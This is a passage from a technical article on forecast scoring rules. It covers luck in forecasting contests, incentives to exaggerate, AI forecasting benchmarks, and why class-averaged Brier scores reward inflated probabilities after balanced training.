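Luck matters just as much when neither forecaster says "never". Serafini and colleagues compared two earthquake forecasts for 10,000 map cells, one giving each cell a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and the other a third of that. They calculated a confidence interval for the difference in scores and chose a winner only if the interval excluded zero. Both the Brier and the logarithmic score favored the higher forecast if more than 12 cells had an earthquake and the lower one if fewer than 2 did. Counts from 2 to 12 were inconclusive. If the higher forecast were exactly right, an average of ten cells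 would have an earthquake, and the chance of more than 12 would be only about 21%. Ten thousand cases would thus usually fail to show that the correct forecast was better than one three times too low.

A model's score also varies between samples because the number of events does. If the 10,000 cases in the running example were drawn again, there could easily be 80 or 120 events instead of 100. Model A would then score 0.0079 or 0.0119, and the difference between those scores is nearly six times Model D's advantage over Model A. For a fair comparison, two models should therefore be scored on the same cases, so that an unusual number of events affects both.

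For more ordinary questions, MacKay's rule of thumb is that if two forecasters typically differ by 10 points, their average scores over 100 questions need to differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an implausible explanation. He ran forecasting contests for football tournaments in his mathematics department and won the first by 0.002, which he attributes to luck.

### Why contests reward exaggeration

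Luck becomes a larger problem when many forecasters compete. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a contest with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The contestants' typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points, and the contestant with the lowest total squared error won. With two contestants, the more accurate one usually won. With 300, the winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the very best forecasters never won.

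The best forecasters give nearly the true probabilities, so their scores are nearly the same. Less accurate contestants differ more from one another, and in a large group some will happen to err toward the actual outcomes. Aldous illustrates this with 100 questions whose true probability is 50%. A perfect forecaster scores exactly 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 26 but about a 15% chance of beating 25. Among hundreds of such contestants, the best score should be about 23.

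The paradox depends on Aldous's assumptions. When he gave even the best contestants errors of at least 10 or 15 points, accurate forecasters became the most likely winners, though by a smaller margin than intuition suggests. He also assumed that contestants' errors are independent, but real contestants read the same news and probably err in the same direction. The simulation shows that winning one contest can be weak evidence of skill, but not how weak it is in practice.

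Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) showed in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* that forecasters who want to beat a rival typically do best by exaggerating their probabilities toward 0 or 1, even under a proper score. A calibrated forecaster who does this looks overconfident to anyone who takes the stated probabilities at face value.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, explain why forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate when the best score wins a prize. In their example, one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and her rival believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says more than 90%, she wins whenever it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. The incentive is even stronger with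 a rare event. A forecaster who believes in a 2% chance and faces a rival who says 1% can expect to win 2% of the time by being honest and 98% of the time by saying 0. Saying 0 worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0004, and the prize does not depend on her expected score.

Witkowski and colleagues quote a real contestant who thought this way, the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on the data-science site Kaggle. He modeled both the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the highest chance of a prize.

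A long contest does not necessarily make honest forecasting the best strategy. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that a forecaster who is far ahead can improve her chance of winning by moving her forecasts toward 50%. In one example, a contestant knows that each event has a chance of either 10% or 90%, while the others know nothing and say about 50%. With at least 32 events, the informed contestant is more likely to win if she says 30% and 70% than if she is honest. Her expected lead shrinks, but her score also varies less, so she is less likely to lose that lead. A contest winner's forecasts can therefore be underconfident as well as overconfident. MacKay also made more cautious forecasts for the last few games of his department's first contest to protect his lead.

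Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty the strictly best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. They instead use a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning depends on how her proper score compares with the others'. When there are many events, the organizer holds one lottery per event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. If the forecasters believe the events are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

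Some platforms have changed the Brier score in a way that rewards exaggeration even if nobody is competing for a prize. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) analyzes a version weighted by participation rate. For an event with a 25% chance of happening on each of five days, honest forecasts have an expected score of 0.193 under this version, and exaggerated ones have a better score of 0.182. Under a proper version, honest forecasts have the better expected score, 0.154 against 0.160.

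### AI forecasting benchmarks

The same problems affect benchmarks of how well AI models predict real events, which often use Brier scores and include many questions that resolve "no". In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), researchers trained a language model on questions about news events, with scoring rules as the reward. Of the 965 questions in the final test, 28.5% resolved "yes". The model trained on the Brier score had a Brier score of 0.165, and always forecasting 28.5% would have scored 0.204. The model's skill score is therefore about 0.19, the same as Model B's, although its Brier score is about twenty times as high.

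*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) makes the base-rate comparison central to its benchmark of 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models saw only the question and could not search for information. On questions resolved from mid-2025 onward, always forecasting the base rate scored 0.216, which implies that about 32% of them had the less common answer. Four Claude models from Anthropic, since replaced by newer versions, scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Those scores are well below the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but the skill scores relative to the base-rate forecast are only 0.11 to 0.15. Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much smaller open model, scored 0.234, better than always saying 50% but worse than always stating the base rate.

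How a benchmark handles questions with several possible answers also affects the base rate. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) averages the squared errors over all the outcomes of an event. If exactly one of ten candidates can win, nine of the ten outcomes resolve "no", and a forecaster who gives each candidate 10% scores 0.09. *Forecast-Dojo* adds the squared errors instead, so the same forecast scores 0.9. With two candidates, a 50–50 forecast scores 0.25 with averaging and 0.5 with adding. More candidates therefore lower an uninformed forecaster's score on *LLM-as-a-Prophet* and raise it on *Forecast-Dojo*.

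A Brier score averaged over questions with different base rates mostly reflects those with the most uncertain outcomes. If half of a benchmark's questions concern events with a 50% chance and the other half events with a 1% chance, a forecaster who gives exactly those probabilities would get 96% of their total score from the first half. A model could misstate the probability of every rare event by a factor of five and hardly change its average.

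Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers of AI models can also benefit from exaggerated forecasts, because many benchmark questions depend on the same few events. They imagine a developer in 2023 who considers the next US presidential election a toss-up. A model that picks one winner and bases all its political forecasts on that guess has a 50% chance of an excellent score, and so a much better chance of topping the benchmark than a calibrated model. The contestant has the same incentive, but here one guess can decide the score on many questions.

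Forecasters' scores are often close enough for luck to matter. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that an AI forecaster might beat a busy prediction market by only 0.01 to 0.03 in Brier score. If the forecaster typically differs from the market by 10 percentage points, it would take about 400 questions to distinguish an advantage of 0.01 from chance, by MacKay's rule of thumb.

Simulated events avoid some of these difficulties because their true probabilities are known. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asks models about events in simulated worlds, so it can measure the excess Brier score, the part due to the forecaster's error alone. The 24 models had an average excess of 0.141, which corresponds to a typical error of about 38 percentage points. A forecaster who always said 50% had an excess of 0.075, lower than that of every model.

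This result is partly due to the choice of questions. The benchmark selected worlds so that the true probabilities were spread across the range, which favors a constant forecast of 50%. *ForecastBench-Sim* calculates how such a selection affects a forecaster who knows only the original average. If the selected probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that forecaster's expected excess is 1/12 plus the squared distance between the original average and 50%. For an event that originally happens 10% of the time, this is 0.243, against 0.083 for always saying 50%. Knowing that the event was originally rare thus makes the forecaster's score much worse, because the selection has made the event common. Reweighting the questions to allow for this raised the constant forecast's excess to 0.096, still lower than every model's.

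## Why does scoring each class separately reward inflated probabilities?

The plain Brier score barely penalizes a forecaster who says a rare event will never happen. Some researchers therefore use the stratified version, which scores events and non-events separately so that the many non-events don't hide failures on the few events. But ranking models by the event score, or by the unweighted average of the two scores, favors models that overstate the risk, because the forecast with the best expected score under either measure is higher than the true probability.

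### The stratified Brier score

Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, proposed the split. They extended the work in *Improving class probability estimates for imbalanced data* (2014). The score has two parts:

- the event part, which is the mean of (1 − p)² over the cases where the event happened
- the non-event part, which is the mean of p² over the cases where it did not

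The plain Brier score combines them in proportion to the size of each class:

Brier score = π × event part + (1 − π) × non-event part.

When the base rate is 1%, the ordinary Brier score gives the event part a weight of 0.01 and the non-event part 0.99. The class-averaged Brier score gives each part a weight of one half. In *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers*, Mosquera, Ferrer and colleagues (2021) add the two parts and call the sum the "Balanced Brier" score. It is twice the class-averaged score, so it ranks models in the same order.

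According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026), Wallace and Dahabreh justified scoring each class separately by analogy with accuracy, the share of cases a classifier gets right. If 1% of patients have a disease, a classifier that never flags anyone is 99% accurate. Analysts therefore report sensitivity, the share of events the classifier flags, and specificity, the share of non-events it leaves unflagged. The classifier that never flags anyone has 100% specificity but 0% sensitivity.

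Mosquera and colleagues make the same argument about the Brier score. A model that always predicts a probability of 0 scores only 0.01 when the base rate is 1%, but the event part of its score is 1, the worst possible value. Researchers still score each class separately. For example, Więckowska, Kubiak and Guzik (2025) did so for a reference model at base rates from 1% to 99% in *Prediction error of the reference model in each class*.

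Prati and Johari prove that if every forecast is 0 or 1, the event part equals 1 minus the sensitivity, and the non-event part equals 1 minus the specificity. The event part therefore has the same weakness as sensitivity. A model that gives every case a probability of 100% has a sensitivity of 100% and an event part of 0, which is a perfect score. A model that gives every case a probability of 0% likewise has a perfect non-event part.

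A common reason for splitting the score by class is that the plain version favors the common class. *Evaluating the three-level approach of the U-smile method for imbalanced binary classification* lists the Brier score among the measures that "prioritise the majority class". The majority class does get most of the weight, but when a calibrated model gives low probabilities, most of the squared error comes from the events. If the model gives a group of cases a probability p, a share p of them are events, each with an error of (1 − p)², and a share 1 − p are non-events, each with an error of p². The events contribute p(1 − p)² and the non-events (1 − p)p², so the events account for a share 1 − p of the group's total, which is nearly all of it when the event is rare. Model A's squared errors add up to 99, and 98 of that comes from the 100 events. Giving the events more weight penalizes a forecast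 of "never" more heavily, but it also changes which forecast is best.

### The best forecast when outcomes have weights

Suppose an analyst multiplies the squared error by w₁ if the event happens and by w₀ if it does not. If the event's true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

w₁q(1 − p)² + w₀(1 − q)p².

As p rises, the first term falls and the second grows. The total is lowest where the two effects balance, which is where

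w₁q(1 − p) = w₀(1 − q)p.

Solving for p gives the best forecast:

p* = w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q)).

If the weights are equal, the best forecast p* equals the true probability q, so the score is strictly proper, as the plain Brier score is. If w₁ is larger than w₀, p* is above q for every uncertain event, so a forecaster gains by overstating the risk. If w₀ is 0, so that only events count, p* is 100% for any possible event.

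The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The best forecast multiplies the true odds by w₁/w₀. In the class-averaged score, the 100 events in the running example get half the total weight and the 9,900 non-events get the other half. One event therefore counts as much as 99 non-events, so w₁/w₀ is 99. A true probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, which become 1 to 1, or 50%. A true probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which become 11 to 1, or 92%.

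| True probability | Best forecast under the class-averaged score |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 60% | 99.3% |

A forecaster can benefit from inflating probabilities without knowing the formula. For a given q, the expected weighted score depends only on the squared distance between p and p*, so the forecast closer to p* always has the better expected score. With a weight ratio of 99, a forecast of 100% is closer to p* than an honest forecast is whenever the true probability is above 1/98, or about 1.02%. For example, if the true probability is 2% and the weights are 99 and 1, the expected penalty is 1.90 for an honest forecast, 0.98 for a forecast of 100%, and 0.66 for the best forecast, 67%.

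The class-averaged score rewards only overestimates. Since p* is above q, a forecast of 0 is farther from p* than q is, so it always has a worse expected score than q. For this score, Collell and colleagues are therefore right to warn about overestimates, but their warning about crisp forecasts holds only for those at the 100% end.

### The same problem with any proper score

Replacing the squared error with another proper score does not help. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, showed that multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper. Lerch and colleagues present this result and the forecast that such a score rewards, which is the true distribution multiplied by the weights and rescaled to add up to 1.

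The expected weighted score is a sum over the possible outcomes, where each term is the outcome's weight times its true probability times its unweighted score. Multiplying each weight by its true probability and rescaling the products to add up to 1 gives a new set of probabilities. Apart from a constant factor, the expected weighted score is what the expected unweighted score would be if the outcomes had these new probabilities. A proper score is best in expectation when the forecaster states the probabilities that the outcomes actually have, so the weighted score is best when the forecaster states the new probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, the new probability of yes is w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q)), the same p* as before.

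With equal class weights, the logarithmic score is therefore also best when the forecast is 50% for an event with a true probability of 1%. If a developer trains a classifier with class weights in the loss function, the forecasts p* minimize the weighted loss, so the trained model will tend to overstate the probability of the rare class.

Weights can also push forecasts down. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) studied forecasts that consist of a single number, such as tomorrow's price. Many businesses judge these by the absolute percentage error, which divides each miss by the actual value and so gives small outcomes the largest weights. In a simulation of 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset, forecasting the true expected value each day gave an average absolute percentage error, written as a ratio, of about 258,000. Always forecasting 0.05 gave about 14,000.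 The best forecast under this measure was as close to zero as possible, while under the ordinary absolute error it was a little under half the expected value.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Giving ordinary outcomes zero weight means scoring forecasts only on extreme events. People often do this informally when they ask after a disaster who saw it coming. Lerch and colleagues give the example of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed 309 people. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced two-year sentence for the official.

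Lerch and colleagues call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. If people judge forecasters only when a catastrophe has happened, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy, and forecasters have to choose between honest forecasts and a good reputation.

They demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated observations. Each was the sum of a predictable part and random noise, and the noise accounted for two-thirds of the variance. There were three forecasters:

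- The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and used it as the forecast.
- The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the overall distribution and always forecast its average of 0.
- The "extremist" knew the predictable part but added 2.5 to it every time.

The overall distribution had a standard deviation of 1, so the extremist's bias was very large. The table shows the scores on all observations and on only the largest 5%, those above 1.64. The logarithmic scores are for full probability distributions centered on each forecast. Lower values are better for all the scores.

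| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all | Mean squared error, top 5% | Logarithmic score, all | Logarithmic score, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

On all the observations, the extremist's squared error was ten times the perfect forecaster's. On the top 5%, the extremist won on both measures.

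Extreme observations are usually extreme partly by luck, which no forecaster can predict. Observations above 1.64 average about 2.06 in this distribution, but on average only about 0.69 of that, a third, is predictable. The perfect forecaster therefore falls about 1.4 short in these cases, while the extremist overshoots by about 1.1. The extremist's constant bias makes its forecasts closer on average in the cases the analyst selected.

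The result depends on how predictable the observations are. When Lerch and colleagues made the noise small, the perfect forecaster scored best on the extreme observations too, because its forecasts were already close to the outcomes and adding 2.5 to them overshot badly. The dilemma therefore arises when events are hard to predict, which is also when analysts of rare events are most likely to be disappointed by their models' forecasts and look for another score.

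For quantities such as rainfall, analysts can emphasize extremes without this problem by weighting thresholds instead of outcomes. Gneiting and Ranjan's score averages the Brier scores for exceeding each threshold, with more weight on high thresholds. It remains proper, and under it the extremist scored worst, at 0.575 compared with 0.018 for the perfect forecaster. But a yes-or-no event has only one threshold, so weighting it would multiply every model's Brier score by the same number.

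### Model E

The running example shows how much the class-averaged score can reward exaggeration. Model E flags the same 1,000 cases as Model D but gives them a probability of 100% instead of 9%. Only 90 of those cases are events, so 91% of its alarms are false. It gives the other 9,000 cases 0%, although 10 of them are events.

| Model | Event part | Non-event part | Class-averaged score | Plain Brier score |
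|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.100 | 0.0919 | 0.096 | 0.0920 |
| B | 0.400 | 0.0040 | 0.202 | 0.0080 |
| C | 0.493 | 0.0015 | 0.247 | 0.0064 |
| D | 0.845 | 0.0007 | 0.423 | 0.0092 |
| A | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 0.490 | 0.0099 |

Model E has the best class-averaged score of the five and by far the worst plain score, more than nine times that of Model A. The class-averaged score also reverses the ranking of B and its calibrated version, C. B scores better because it raises the forecast for the top group of 100 cases from 60% to 100%, close to the 99.3% that would give that group its best class-averaged score.

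B also lowers the forecast for the large group from 0.4% to 0, which moves it further from 29%, the best forecast for that group under the class-averaged score. This worsens B's score by about 0.002, far less than the 0.047 improvement from the top group.

The class-averaged score of a crisp model can be calculated by counting errors. A false alarm has 1/99 of the weight of a missed event, so E's 910 false alarms count as much as 9.2 missed events. Adding its 10 misses gives a total of 19.2. B has 40 misses and 40 false alarms, for a total of 40.4. Dividing these totals by 200 gives the class-averaged scores. E scores better because it finds 30 more events than B, while its 870 extra false alarms count as much as fewer than nine missed events.

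A forecaster who says 50% for every case also does well. Both parts of the score are 0.25, so their average is too. That beats A and D and is within 0.003 of C, the best model under the plain score, even though the forecaster uses no information about the cases and overstates the average risk by a factor of 50.

Reporting the two parts side by side avoids an arbitrary average, but the parts can still be hard to interpret. E's non-event part of 0.092 corresponds to ten false alarms for every correct alarm, but it seems small to a reader who doesn't know the base rate. With the base rate, a reader can also recover the plain score from the two parts.

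### Why calibrated forecasts look too low for events

Another way to examine the classes separately is to average the model's predicted probabilities over the events alone. Even calibrated forecasts have a low average among events, unless the model can identify every event with certainty, so a low average doesn't by itself show that the model underestimates the rare class.

Model D gave a probability of 9% to 90 of the 100 events in the running example and 0.11% to the other 10. Its average is 8%, even though D is perfectly calibrated. The other two calibrated models, C and A, average 36% and 1%. E has the highest average of the five models, at 90%.

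There is a general formula for calibrated models:

average forecast among events = π + resolution / π.

Resolution is the part of the Brier score that measures how much event rates differ between groups. If a model is calibrated, a group with forecast p contains events in proportion to p, so the average forecast among events is the mean of p² over all cases, divided by the event rate π. The mean of p² is π² plus the resolution, so the average is π + resolution/π. For D, this is 0.01 + 0.00071/0.01, or about 8%. For a calibrated model, the average therefore measures discrimination, and it can reach 100% only if every event gets a forecast of 100%.

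Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2025), in *Analyzing decision tree bias towards the minority class*, describe a million simulated cases in which the event had an average probability of about 0.22% and no case had a true probability above 6%. Even a model that forecast the true probabilities would give every event at most 6%, so its event part would be at least 0.94², or 0.88. Phelps and colleagues use this example to dispute Wallace and Dahabreh's conclusion that classifiers systematically underestimate the probability of rare events, arguing that small forecasts for events are not necessarily too small.

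The same caution applies to the event part of the stratified score. Mosquera and colleagues trained a neural network to detect diseases in two large collections of chest X-rays. The event part was higher than the plain Brier score for the rarer conditions, and they concluded that the network performed worse on the rare class. This comparison can't show that the network's probabilities were wrong, though it may well have detected rare conditions poorly. Model A is perfectly calibrated, yet its event part is 99 times its plain score. Mosquera and colleagues note that a high "Balanced Brier" score can come from poor calibration, poor discrimination or both.

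*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) explains the effect with supermarket sales forecasts. Suppose every forecast of an item's average daily sales is correct. Items that sold nothing on a given day still had forecasts above zero, so they all look overestimated. The best sellers tend to look underestimated, because many of them were lucky that day. An analyst who groups the items by actual sales will therefore find a bias in perfect forecasts.

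Tichy recommends grouping by forecast instead. An analyst can take all the items forecast to sell about ten units and check whether they sold about ten on average. This grouping finds no bias in calibrated forecasts, except by chance, because calibration means that average sales in each group match the forecast. Lerch and colleagues give the same advice and say that no general theory exists for interpreting forecasts grouped by outcome.

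### When equal class weights are legitimate

The forecast p* would be right for a population where half the cases are events, but it is wrong for the population that the cases came from. Model D flags 90% of the events and 9.2% of the non-events. If it flagged the same shares in the balanced population, events would make up 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.092), or 91%, of the cases it flagged. That is also the p* for a true probability of 9%.

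The class-averaged score therefore estimates the plain Brier score in a balanced population. It makes sense to use if the model will be applied to such a population, provided the analyst first converts the forecasts to the new base rate. Suppose a bank develops a fraud model on all payments, of which 1% are fraudulent, but will use it on a list in which half are. The bank should multiply the odds of every forecast by 99 before calculating the class-averaged score.

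| Model | Forecasts after conversion | Score before conversion | Score after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 91% or 10% | 0.423 | 0.087 |
| E | 100% or 0% | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| C | 99.3% or 29% | 0.247 | 0.145 |
| B | 100% or 0% | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| A | 50% for all | 0.490 | 0.250 |

Conversion does not change forecasts of 0 and 100%, because multiplying odds of zero or infinity by 99 has no effect. B and E therefore keep their scores, and the calibrated models C and D now beat their respective crisp versions, B and E. D also beats C, which scored better at the original base rate. When half the cases are events, finding 90% of them, as D does, improves the score more than raising fewer but more accurate alarms, as C does.

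The conversion assumes that only the base rate changes and that the events and the non-events each look the same as before. This assumption often fails. If the bank's list comes from an earlier screening step, the honest payments on it will be the ones that looked suspicious, and the model will give them higher forecasts than it gives to ordinary honest payments. The converted forecasts would then be too high. The bank can avoid the assumption by recording outcomes for a sample of payments from the list and calculating the plain Brier score on them.

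Under the same assumption, the two parts of the stratified score do not depend on the base rate. Prati and Johari count this as an advantage and suggest the two parts or their sum to anyone who needs a calibration summary that doesn't change with the base rate. But they also prove that calibration itself changes with the base rate. If any forecast value occurs among both events and non-events, a model that is calibrated at one base rate is miscalibrated at every other. Model D's forecast of 9% is exactly right when 1% of cases are events and far too low when 50% are, yet the model's event and non-event parts are the same in both populations. The pair cannot measure calibration, because it stays the same while a model goes from perfectly calibrated to badly miscalibrated. Prati and Johari acknowledge that the pair mixes calibration with how concentrated the forecasts are, and that weights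 of this kind do not generally make the true probability the best forecast.

Conversion is also necessary in the opposite direction, because developers often train classifiers on data they have balanced by discarding non-events or repeating events. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* analyzes what this does to the probabilities from clinical models and proposes a formula for correcting them. If the training data were balanced and the real base rate is 1%, the correction divides the odds by 99, so a forecast of 50% becomes 1%, and one of 92% becomes 10%. An analyst who skips this correction and relies on the class-averaged score will not notice the error. Model D with its forecasts inflated to 91% and 10% has a class-averaged score of 0.087, better than any of the five models, but its plain score on the original cases is 0.085, about nine times that of the uninflated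 D.

Some analysts may want to give events more weight because missing one is more harmful than a false alarm. That is a good reason to act on smaller probabilities, but not to inflate the reported ones. If a missed event is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the user should act on any probability above 1%. Applied to Model D's calibrated forecasts, this rule selects the same 1,000 cases that Model E flags, and the user still knows that only 9% of them will be events.

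## What happened when researchers judged calibration by class-by-class scores?

Two teams found that models trained on balanced data had better Brier scores on rare events than models trained on the original class mix. Wallace and Dahabreh took this as evidence that balancing corrects the probabilities of rare events. Collell and colleagues attributed the result to the score itself, because their balanced models overstated those probabilities.

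### The case for balancing the training data

Wallace and Dahabreh report that classifiers trained on imbalanced data "systematically underestimate the probabilities for minority class instances", even when overall calibration looks good. To correct this, they draw many balanced samples from the training data, calibrate a classifier on each, and average the forecasts, which is a form of bagging. They report that this greatly improved performance on the minority class and had little effect on overall calibration.

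The first finding does not establish a fault. As Phelps and colleagues object, a calibrated model of a hard-to-predict event normally has good overall calibration and low forecasts for events. The event part also changes with the base rate even when calibration does not. A forecaster who always states the base rate π is perfectly calibrated, but has an event part of (1 − π)², which falls from 0.98 to 0.0001 as π rises from 1% to 99%.

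Models can still underestimate rare events for real reasons. One is a small-sample bias that the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng described for logistic regression in 2001. Logistic regression estimates the logarithm of the odds, and when events are rare, the estimate is too low on average. For a model with no predictors, the shortfall is about

(0.5 − π) / (nπ(1 − π)),

where n is the number of cases. With 1,000 cases and a base rate of 1%, this is 0.05, enough to turn a risk of 1% into 0.95%. With 10,000 cases it is ten times smaller.

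Another reason is that an overall measure can hide a large error in a small group. Suppose a model sorts cases into the same two groups as Model B and forecasts 20% for the 100 flagged cases, 60 of which are events. It understates their risk by 40 percentage points. But because these are only 1% of all cases, the average gap between forecast and observed frequency is 0.4 percentage points if the other forecasts are right.

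Balanced training isn't needed to fix either problem. It multiplies the odds by about 99 when the base rate is 1%, while correcting the small-sample bias in the example above means multiplying them by about 1.05.

The lower event part that Wallace and Dahabreh report also does not show that the probabilities became more accurate, though balancing may have made some of them so. Raising the forecast for the same 100 flagged cases from 20% to 100% would lower the event part from 0.78 to 0.40 and leave the plain Brier score unchanged, because both forecasts are 40 points from the correct 60%. The correct forecast has an event part of 0.49, which is worse than the 0.40 for the 100% forecast.

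### Thirty-six data sets

Collell and colleagues used 36 public data sets with two classes. The smallest had 133 cases and the largest 20,000, and the rare class made up between 2.3% and 46.6% of cases. Every method averaged the forecasts of up to 100 decision trees, which sort cases into groups by asking successive questions about their features. The methods differed in the data they gave each tree:

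- **Natural mix**, their own proposal, draws a random sample that keeps the original class proportions.
- **Exact balancing** keeps every event and discards non-events at random until the classes are equal.
- **Rough balancing** does the same, but the number of non-events varies from tree to tree.
- **SMOTE** creates artificial events by interpolating between real ones, and also discards some non-events.

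The three balanced methods had significantly better event parts, and the natural mix had a significantly better non-event part. If a lower event part means better calibration for the rare class, the proposed method was worse calibrated for the class that mattered most.

Both differences follow from how high the forecasts are. A model that gives every case a higher probability than another model does will have a lower event part and a higher non-event part, whichever model is closer to the truth. The statistical evidence was overwhelming, but it showed only that the forecasts differed. The running example shows the same pattern. The second row shows the forecasts that Model D would give after training on balanced data.

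| Model D's forecasts | Event part | Non-event part | Plain Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated: 9% or 0.11% | 0.845 | 0.0007 | 0.0092 |
| After balanced training: 91% or 10% | 0.089 | 0.085 | 0.085 |

Collell and colleagues checked the forecasts with reliability plots, which compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. The natural-mix ensemble was close to calibrated on 21 of the 36 data sets. The balanced methods generally overestimated the probability of the rare class, and they were also poorly calibrated on the data sets where the natural-mix ensemble was.

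The figure of 21 is rough because Collell and colleagues judged closeness by eye and some data sets had very few events. One had about 13 events among 173 cases, and the plots spread those few events over ten bins. They also split each data set in half, trained on one half and tested on the other, swapped the halves, and repeated this five times. Each case therefore appears five times in the plots, which makes them look better supported than they are. The overestimation by the balanced methods is more certain, because theory predicts it.

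Models trained on the natural mix could find events without inflated probabilities. Collell and colleagues proved that flagging every case whose true probability exceeds the base rate gives the best average of sensitivity and specificity. With this decision threshold, the natural mix beat exact balancing on 26 data sets and lost on 9, and it beat rough balancing on 20 and lost on 15. At a threshold of 1%, the calibrated Model D flags its 1,000 higher-risk cases and reaches 90% on the same average.

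They overlooked this result when they tested Platt scaling, a method that fits a logistic curve to convert a classifier's outputs into probabilities. When they flagged cases above 50%, Platt scaling did worse than the natural mix on 34 of the 36 data sets. In the longer 2018 paper, Collell and colleagues argue that this threshold should work well if the probabilities are calibrated. But Model D is perfectly calibrated and never forecasts more than 9%, so a 50% threshold flags nobody. The comparison shows that 50% is a poor threshold for rare events, but it doesn't show whether Platt scaling calibrated the forecasts.

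### Which parts of the verdict hold

Collell and colleagues attribute their results to "a shortcoming of the Brier score" and give several reasons. The first, that overestimated probabilities lower the event part of the score, is correct.

They also argue that the score ignores the information in forecasts other than 0% or 100%. This is wrong for both the plain and the class-by-class versions, since raising a forecast from 30% to 40% changes both. But the score for events alone leaves out the non-events that received the same forecast, and without them nobody can tell whether 40% was too high.

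They also argue that changing the decision threshold has little effect when forecasts are crisp. That is true of Model B, which flags the same 100 cases at every threshold between 0 and 100%. A user who becomes more worried about missed events cannot get a longer list by lowering the threshold. This is a good reason to avoid crisp forecasts, but B already gets a worse plain score than its calibrated version, C.

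Their advice to use the "(stratified) Brier score" with caution is therefore sound for the stratified score. Their evidence does not apply to the plain score, because the result they set out to explain is a difference in the scores for single classes. The class-averaged score gives all classes equal importance, which can hide miscalibration of the rare ones. For example, the inflated version of Model D has a much better class-averaged score than the calibrated version. The 2018 paper defends the class-averaged score, however, arguing that equal importance helps analysts spot miscalibration of rare classes.

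Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimental Investigation of Calibration Techniques for Imbalanced Data*, extended the warning to the plain Brier score. They split it into a calibration part and a "refinement" part, which they describe as measuring how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1, and conclude that the score may favor methods that push probabilities toward those extremes.

Their own formula does not support that conclusion, because exaggerating the forecasts cannot by itself improve the refinement part of the score. That part is the mean of c(1 − c), and the forecasts affect it only by determining which cases are grouped together. If a model pushes its forecasts outward and the groups stay the same, the refinement part stays the same too. If two groups end up with the same forecast, they merge, which can worsen the refinement part but never improve it. For example, two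 equally large groups with event rates of 0 and 20% contribute 0.08 on average when separate and 0.09 when merged.

The plain Brier score was fairly well suited to Huang and colleagues' experiment. They trained four kinds of classifier on 24 imbalanced data sets and passed each classifier's outputs through four recalibration methods. Because the methods started from the same ranking of the cases, most of the difference between their scores should come from calibration, though some methods also merge cases, which slightly reduces discrimination. Huang and colleagues were still right to add a direct measure of calibration, the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies. On that measure, isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the outcomes, was the best method for all four classifiers, although it was unstable when the imbalance was severe.

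### Undoing the effect of balanced training

Later researchers treated the inflation as a known defect and looked for ways to remove it. *Using Platt’s Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* describes the predictions of models trained after discarding non-events as "severely biased". The simplest correction is to multiply the model's odds by β, the share of non-events kept for training (1/99 in the running example).

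This repair is exact only if the model's forecasts are correct for the balanced data. *Challenges learning from imbalanced data using tree-based models* (2024) shows that it can fail for random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees that choose from a random subset of the predictors at each split. After the correction, the estimated share of events in the population could be too high, and it changed with the forest's settings, including the number of predictors, even though these settings have no effect on how often the event happens.

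One reason for the upward bias may be that errors that cancel before the correction no longer cancel after it. Suppose the right balanced-data forecast for a group of cases is 90%, and the forest gives half of them 85% and the other half 95%. Multiplying the odds by 1/99 turns 85% into 5.4% and 95% into 16.1%, for an average of 10.8% instead of the correct 8.3%. The correction greatly magnifies errors near 100%, and if every tree gives the event a probability of 100%, the forecast stays at 100% whatever the value of β.

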